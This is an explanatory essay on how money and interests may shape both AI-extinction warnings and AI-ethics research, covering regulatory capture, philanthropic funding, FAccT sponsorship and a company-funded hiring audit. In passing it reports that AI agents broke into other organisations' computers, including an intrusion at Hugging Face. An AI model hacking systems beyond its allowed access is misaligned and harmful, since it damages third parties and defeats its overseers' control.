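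A speaker's motive is no reason to doubt an argument whose steps the listener can check. The proof checker Lean would have accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis whoever had submitted it. Anyone can likewise examine the claim that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, which is part of the case for extinction risk. But when an insider puts the risk at 10%, or describes what happens inside a laboratory, outsiders mostly have to take the insider's word for it. Similarly, if critics gain from dismissing the danger, that is a reason to give their predictions less weight, but not to reject their arguments.

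### Warnings as advertising

According to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Gebru has Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in mind when she accuses AI companies of marketing their systems as superintelligent. The Contrarian, an American political newsletter, explained in September 2026 how such marketing might work, arguing that awe at a technology's power attracts funding and that a slowdown might give some companies more time to raise their profits before selling shares to the public.

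The newsletter also accuses companies of using the technology as an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. OpenAI called the intrusion at Hugging Face a "warning shot". If it did so to escape blame, it did not succeed, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating the company.

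OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when the September warnings appeared, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that some unnamed critics thought Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown to win over investors. The critics inferred this from the timing, but the warnings may also have come then because the companies had spent the summer dealing with agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

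Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, considers it implausible that the warnings are marketing. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. He accepts that a product that might kill everyone may sound too powerful to do without. But politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses on data centres, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations.

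His reply depends on how likely a pause was. If awe adds 5% to a company's value and a pause would take away 40%, a warning benefits the company as long as it raises the chance of a pause by less than 12.5 percentage points. Trump rejected calls to slow down, and Anthropic sold its shares about ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, so the warnings cost less than Kantrowitz expected. But nobody could have been sure of that in September. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, but the episode showed that a reputation for building dangerous models could cost a company sales.

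The warnings also began long before today's AI companies existed. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of AGI. Its staff turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, ten years before OpenAI was founded. But Yudkowsky also introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. The warnings therefore can't have started as advertising for these companies, though the companies may have found them useful since. The Contrarian makes only this weaker claim. It accepts that many people sincerely fear extinction, and suggests that their view became standard in the industry partly because it was convenient.

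### Rules that suit the companies

People who want stricter laws for AI companies and people who want fewer laws both accuse the companies of regulatory capture. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

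Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company.

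Sacks and Gebru use the same phrase for nearly opposite complaints. Sacks fears strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow, whereas Gebru fears that companies will avoid strict rules by regulating themselves. Libertarian groups were already making Sacks's argument in 2023, according to Vox's *The AI rules that US policymakers are considering, explained*.

Fixed costs are the main reason for Sacks's fear. If a licence cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, published in the partisan newsletter Malone News, compares AI companies to the large Chicago meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers persuaded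 it to keep paying the inspectors from public funds, and their smaller competitors had to meet the new requirements too. But the packers' interest in inspection didn't mean the public had no reason to worry about the meat.

Deborah Raji, who has studied AI products that don't work, warned in 2023 that licences for advanced AI would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation Open Philanthropy, answered that rules covering only the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups. Both statements come from a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Levine is right about start-ups that stay small, but one that wanted to compete with OpenAI would eventually have to build a model covered by the rules, and would have far fewer customers to share the cost of complying.

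The companies' positions on particular laws don't follow one strategy. Altman urged Congress to license AI developers, while Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In an essay on 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. OpenAI had previously opposed safety bills there, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The essay's last section is headed "Use the window", and Malone News takes the essay as a sign of capture. Lehane may also have wanted to prevent something worse for the company, since Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier.

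There is better evidence of lobbying against rules on present harms. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, then removed the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination, duty of care and impact assessments. MacCleery writes in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026) that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law. This fits the ethicists' suspicion that companies would rather discuss extinction than discrimination. But the figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show that the companies whose leaders warn of extinction were responsible.

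Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, objects in *Slippery slop* to a different request, Amodei's call for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies agree to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts such agreements because competitors who jointly limit production can usually raise their prices. However, a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so somebody who cared only about safety might ask for the same exemption. Khan describes Amodei's plan as letting companies police themselves, but this description omits his proposal to place outside evaluators inside them. She would prefer mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies, and she points out that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply.

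### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

- controls during training and use that track dangerous abilities and stop models from hacking
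- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reads the auditors' reports and makes the company fix any problems

The accord is 308 words long and names no auditors, deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told AP that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had at least included specific testing guidelines. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Two days after the signing, Gebru accused the companies of regulatory capture.

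The accord supports her complaint that companies are policing themselves, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction helped them do so. Zuckerberg and Huang signed even though both had opposed a broad slowdown, so companies evidently didn't have to predict disaster to accept such terms. The accord also requires less than Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly requested that month. Perhaps the two companies never meant those requests seriously, or the White House would offer nothing stricter.

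AI Central sees a longer plan in the accord's statement that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress did this, the six companies would have written rules they already met, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and auditors. That would be capture in Sacks's sense, but so far it is only a prediction. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also warned that companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors. The FTC has opened an investigation into the industry's leading companies, which it would probably not have done if the industry fully controlled it.

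Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a more formal system, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few leading AI companies may be necessary, but object that such rules don't cover the wider markets in personal data, cloud computing and search that AI depends on.

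### Donors and the field they built

Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind AI safety to the TESCREAL ideologies. Critics say donors' money then spread those ideas beyond the small group that held them. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly finance. Campos and Schiff report that by 2023 it had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI. In 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and increased its total giving across all causes by more than half. It directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

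The table lists some of the grants that Politico reported, together with a later one from Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| 2019 | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| 2021 | The same centre | $42 million | Further support |
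| 2022 | First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | Salaries in government and think tanks |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction | $5.2 million | Not given |
| 2023 | RAND Corporation, a think tank | $15.5 million | Risks from advanced AI, and biosecurity |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1.9 million | A last year of general support |

Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These fellows caused the most controversy. The three senators who led work on AI under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI, and Blumenthal was proposing licences for AI companies. Tim Stretton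 of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement "a conflict of interest" because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and a senior foundation official sat on the company's board. Holden Karnofsky, who built the foundation's AI programme, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy, and Levine said it was wrong to think that money motivated the foundation or the people it funded.

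Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select people for their views on AI. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but which also welcomed "ideological diversity". Fortune (2023) accused the foundation of "covertly" wielding influence, but Politico found some of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying through another organisation hid where the money came from. The payments and personal ties are documented, but Politico identified no bill that a fellow had changed to benefit a company.

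In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety field sustains itself. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from the same movement, join an AI company, and then read safety papers on the movement's forums. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They also describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried expanded it with grants in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt.

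According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which could make its members think too much alike. Ahmed goes further in the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, whose description says the community is sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency." The study by Ahmed and colleagues describes how beliefs spread but doesn't assess whether they are true. It also leaves out comparable communities, including the ethicists, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed.

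It is harder to establish that donors chose the field's questions. Open Philanthropy has paid for work that challenges its positions. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, with first prizes of $50,000. According to Schukraft (2023), it also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters rated the risk of extinction much lower than AI experts did. Still, a donor can influence a field by choosing which questions to offer prizes for, even if it welcomes every answer.

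Some people who want a pause accuse the donors of being too gentle with the companies. A comment on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who writes that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence. The foundation's grant to OpenAI has divided the movement for similar reasons. Critics of the grant say it helped OpenAI speed up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would soon have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave the foundation some say over safety. Neither side can show what would have happened without it.

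### Personal gain

Kantrowitz takes the accusation against individuals more seriously than the one against companies. He writes that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings". The Contrarian points to Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book with Nate Soares became a bestseller and whose institute is among the think tanks that have received millions from Silicon Valley. But the book's success can't explain why Yudkowsky took up the subject, because his institute had already been working on the danger for about twenty years, starting when it had only a few private donors.

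Other people have spoken out at a personal loss. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 over his concerns about AI, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI told AP that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Malone News notes that the *Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive on Coxon's resignation 18 minutes before he announced it. He had evidently planned the publicity, as anyone who wanted the public to hear a warning might.

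Evan Hubinger's motives are harder to judge, because he supported Coxon's warning and kept his job at Anthropic. A critic could conclude that the company finds such warnings useful, while a defender could say that it tolerates dissent. But he also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for making a superintelligence safe, and few companies would want that publicized shortly before selling shares.

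## Interests attributed to the AI ethicists

Critics make similar accusations against the ethicists. They say that ethics researchers depend on the companies they study, that the best-known ethicists have built their reputations on opposing AI and so can't admit that it has improved, and that foundations and political allies shape what they work on. Company money should make researchers too gentle with the industry, whereas a reputation for opposition should make them too harsh, so these motives can hardly both explain one person's views. But the evidence on company money is mostly about university computer scientists and the FAccT conference, while the complaints about reputation are about a few prominent critics.

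### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers often chose the projects and rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Much of the research was sound, but it dealt with safer subjects, such as the basic biology of cancer. A sponsor can therefore distort a field without corrupting anyone, by funding only research that doesn't threaten its business.

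Abdalla and Abdalla studied how common funding from technology companies is among research faculty in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded looser ties, such as a doctoral fellowship or a past internship.

| Faculty whose funding is known | Direct funding from a company | Any financial tie |
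|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Companies had funded ethics researchers just as often as other AI researchers, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. The shares may also be too high, because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the direct funding of another 16 ethics researchers. If none of those 16 had received company money, the 58% would fall to 39%. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he was once an intern at Google, which would count as a tie in his own study.

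The sample includes anyone in these departments who had published at least one ethics paper since 2015. It is weak evidence about the critical wing, since Bender is a linguist at another university and Gebru runs her own institute. But it shows how hard it would be for a government to find a computer science expert with no ties to the industry. Ten of 17 position papers published in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI had at least one author with such a tie.

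Abdalla and Abdalla think people gradually adopt the views of those who pay them or work beside them. They don't accuse individual researchers of dishonesty, and they admit they can't prove the companies intend to influence anyone. They would allow company money for technical problems but want ethics research to be financially independent.

Company funding also has benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a study in which academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel questions. More recent figures exist only for AI research as a whole. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers and found that company-funded work makes up a falling share of papers at leading conferences but increasingly influences what other researchers cite.

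### Who pays for FAccT

*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), commissioned by the conference's organisers, reports that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022. This covered nearly half of the conference's expenses, and 71% of it came from companies. Registration fees brought in $187,000, less than half of the $386,500 needed for essentials such as the venue and streaming. Sponsorship also helps to pay for travel grants, so students and activists would be among the first to suffer if the companies left. But a conference that relies on sponsors for this much of its budget can't easily refuse their demands.

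The steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors in 2022, but the conference still took $75,000 from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledge that such votes may punish companies recently in the news and spare others that behave much the same. Meta returned in 2025. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists nine supporters of that year's conference, seven of them technology companies: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok.

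Sponsorship money is a poor measure of a company's influence at FAccT. Microsoft gave only $5,000 in 2022, the smallest amount on the list, but Microsoft (2022) counted 17 accepted papers and a keynote among its contributions that year. Barocas and Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, and seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft. Barocas himself worked at Microsoft Research, and the review declares his conflict of interest. FAccT lists employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and eBay among its 2026 organisers.

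Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers or speakers and can't decide how the conference spends their money. Reviewers don't see authors' names. The policy also states that taking an organisation's money doesn't imply approval of its conduct, as Barocas and Hildebrandt had recommended. They had also wanted the budget published online, but the organisers share it only at a conference meeting and on the community's Slack.

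These rules should stop a sponsor from getting a particular paper accepted or rejected, but they can't help with papers that nobody writes. In a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a participant said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

### An audit that the company paid for

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) use a 2021 FAccT paper as an example of what can go wrong. In that paper, Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues audited hiring software sold by Pymetrics. The software gave job applicants a series of tests and scored them by their similarity to an employer's successful staff.

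The audit checked whether the software met an American guideline called the four-fifths rule:

selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group ≥ 0.8

If a program selects 50% of white applicants and 41% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.82 and the program passes. With 1,000 applicants from each group, it would select 90 fewer Black applicants than white applicants. The software met this standard in the audit. Young and colleagues object that the standard is a very narrow definition of fairness, and that Wilson's team accepted it from the company instead of questioning it.

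Pymetrics paid for the audit and limited its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

Wilson's team disclosed the funding and the limits in the published paper, and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that auditors with no ties to the company might have reached the same conclusion, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. This objection is serious because readers who see only the favourable audits can't tell how many unfavourable ones were never published.

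Medical researchers have measured this effect. Young and colleagues cite reviews which found that company-sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor's product even when the methods are sound, partly because companies publish selectively. Neither they nor Abdalla and Abdalla compared the conclusions of AI researchers with and without company funding. Their studies therefore show that conflicts of interest are common in AI ethics, but not how much these conflicts have changed the field's findings.

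### Ethics washing

A company engages in ethics washing when it uses ethics teams, principles or research to appear responsible without changing its conduct. Young and colleagues think this is why technology firms support the FAccT conference so enthusiastically. Looking responsible can head off criticism and make regulation seem unnecessary.

Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. It also admitted universities and civil-rights groups. The civil-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. If Access Now was right, the companies gained respectable partners while giving up very little.

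The ethicists developed much of this criticism themselves, and some of them had seen the problem from inside a company. In 2020 Google boasted of more than 200 papers on responsible AI, but that same year it asked Gebru to withdraw the Parrots paper, and she and Mitchell soon lost their jobs. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Google apparently valued ethics research less when the research criticised an important product.

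However, the episode shows that an ethics team can do more than improve its employer's image. Google's researchers wrote a damaging paper about the company's technology, and Google's reaction drew far more attention to the paper.

FAccT published Young and colleagues' attack on FAccT, and AIES, the other main ethics conference, published *The Grey Hoodie Project*. A conference wholly under the companies' control would probably have rejected such work. Young and colleagues have an answer, citing scholars who argue that academic criticism of a university mostly helps to legitimise it. But if publishing critics and rejecting them both count as proof of a conference's dependence, nothing could show that it was independent. It would be more useful to ask how often ethics research has delayed, changed or stopped a product.

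### The refusal to concede progress

Alberto Romero used to quote prominent ethicists often and says he admires their goals. In *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, published in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he writes that he stopped because he found them hostile to anyone who disagreed even slightly, and because he thought they kept belittling language models after millions of people had seen through ChatGPT how useful these could be.

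Romero theorizes that the ethicists ridiculed what the models could do because they wanted the public to blame executives rather than machines. In his view, ridicule was the easiest way to dispel the impression that the machines were intelligent. In another essay, The Algorithmic Bridge compares the ethicists' case to a chain with one weak link, because they joined sound arguments about transparency and governance to the claim that ChatGPT wasn't much good. People who could see that this claim was false then dismissed the rest.

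He quotes Kristian Lum, then at the University of Chicago and involved in running FAccT, who warned that ethicists would lose their credibility if they kept "pushing the snake oil narrative" about language models. She considered the models "incredibly powerful" and thought this made research on their harms more urgent.

Romero declines to name or quote the people he accuses, so readers can't check what he says about their tone. He makes an exception for Margaret Mitchell, whom he calls a role model. He also thinks the ethicists have lost their audience, based on what he saw on Twitter and in the press, but the 2023 figures on searches and followers suggest otherwise.

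Romero's claim about the refusal to concede progress is better supported, since Bender was still describing chatbots' output as remixed text in November 2026. But this doesn't show that she was protecting her reputation, because her description is also consistent with the theory of meaning she has held since before the Parrots paper. Romero himself blames a bad strategy, not a wish for money or fame.

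The field doesn't seem to punish people who acknowledge that the models have improved. ACM lists Lum as a keynote speaker at FAccT in 2025, when she was working at Google DeepMind. Someone who dismisses Bender's opinions because she has a reputation to protect could just as easily dismiss Lum's because of her later employer, although Lum was at a university when she gave the warning.

### Lissack's attack on the Parrots paper

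In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Michael Lissack, who describes himself as a philosopher of science, accuses Bender, Gebru and their co-authors of presenting advocacy as research in their "Stochastic Parrots" paper. His main complaints are that they don't admit they are arguing for a position, don't state the assumptions behind it, and list the harms of large models without weighing them against the benefits.

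His complaint about benefits has some merit. He points out that the paper gives figures for the environmental impact of training but not how often developers do such training or what they gain from it. Patterson and colleagues later showed why this matters when they counted the emissions that engineers had avoided by reusing a design. Goldberg, who liked most of the paper, also found it one-sided.

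The rest of the attack is weaker. Lissack lists twelve assumptions that he believes the paper makes, but he words several so strongly that few people would accept them, such as that environmental costs "cannot ever be offset" and that methods nobody can explain are inferior "under ALL circumstances". He supports the list with line numbers rather than quotations. The paper's advice about documenting data is much more moderate than these assumptions.

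Lissack also compares the paper to the work of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data, and writes that advocacy disguised as research "borders on fraud". But he doesn't accuse Bender and her colleagues of inventing anything, and selecting evidence one-sidedly is much less serious. His article is a preprint responding to a leaked draft of the paper, and he says he isn't a computer scientist. He insists that the article has nothing to do with Gebru's conduct at Google, but states in the same paragraph that her separation from the company was appropriate.

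He agreed with the ethicists on the question that later divided them from their critics. He wrote that a model like GPT-3 doesn't produce coherent reasoning, even when its output resembles it, and that the public needs constant warnings about this.

### Books, prizes and podcasts

Opposition to the industry has made some ethicists well known. Bender wrote *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and they host a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI. Gebru has a book, *Deep Unlearning*, and a Right Livelihood award, and journalists ask her for interviews when an AI company makes news.

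These interests don't show why the ethicists hold their views. Someone who thought companies were misleading the public would write books and give interviews, but so would someone who mainly wanted to be famous. The same is true of Yudkowsky, whose book argued that existential risk from AI is real. Gebru also made a sacrifice early in her career by challenging Google while it was paying her.

Fame can still affect what people say later. A writer known for calling AI a con would be embarrassed to say that it had become very capable, and some readers would feel betrayed. Safety researchers who have predicted extinction for twenty years would find it just as awkward to back down. In both cases, a person's willingness to correct mistakes that favoured their own side is better evidence of honesty than their book sales.

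### Foundation money

Gebru founded DAIR so that its researchers wouldn't depend on technology companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), it started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* names all of them except Rockefeller as funders. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) puts its grant at nearly $200,000, a small share of the total.

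Critics of the Parrots paper have called the ethicists' work political. Goldberg objected to the paper's politics, and Lissack thought it reflected a wish to redistribute resources to marginalised people. Neither claims that a foundation dictated these views, but a foundation can influence research without dictating views by choosing people who already share its aims. Open Philanthropy's grants for work on extinction may have influenced AI safety research in the same way.

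Foundations aren't fully independent of the industry either. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many are funded by fortunes that businesspeople donated, and that they often invest in the companies whose sponsorship a conference might want to avoid. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, created Luminate, the largest foundation sponsor of FAccT in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that academic conferences that seek foundation money may divert it from civil-society groups that help people directly.

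Safety organisations can be much richer than DAIR. FAR AI, a Californian non-profit that does technical safety research, had $24.3 million in revenue and $8.6 million in expenses in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. That revenue was more than six times DAIR's start-up money. The comparison is rough, because the figures are three years apart and an organisation may record a multi-year grant in a single year. But if large donations are a reason to suspect a field's conclusions, that reason applies at least as much to AI safety.

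Even an institute with a small budget can come under pressure from funders, since several people may lose their jobs if one withdraws. Gebru raised this problem when DAIR opened. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) quotes her complaint that "the same big tech leaders who push out people like me" also control large philanthropies and the government's plans for AI research. She wrote that if she antagonised a possible funder, she would be risking her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. DAIR therefore planned to earn more of its income from consulting on AI ethics, which would make it less dependent on foundations but would also mean it had to satisfy paying clients.
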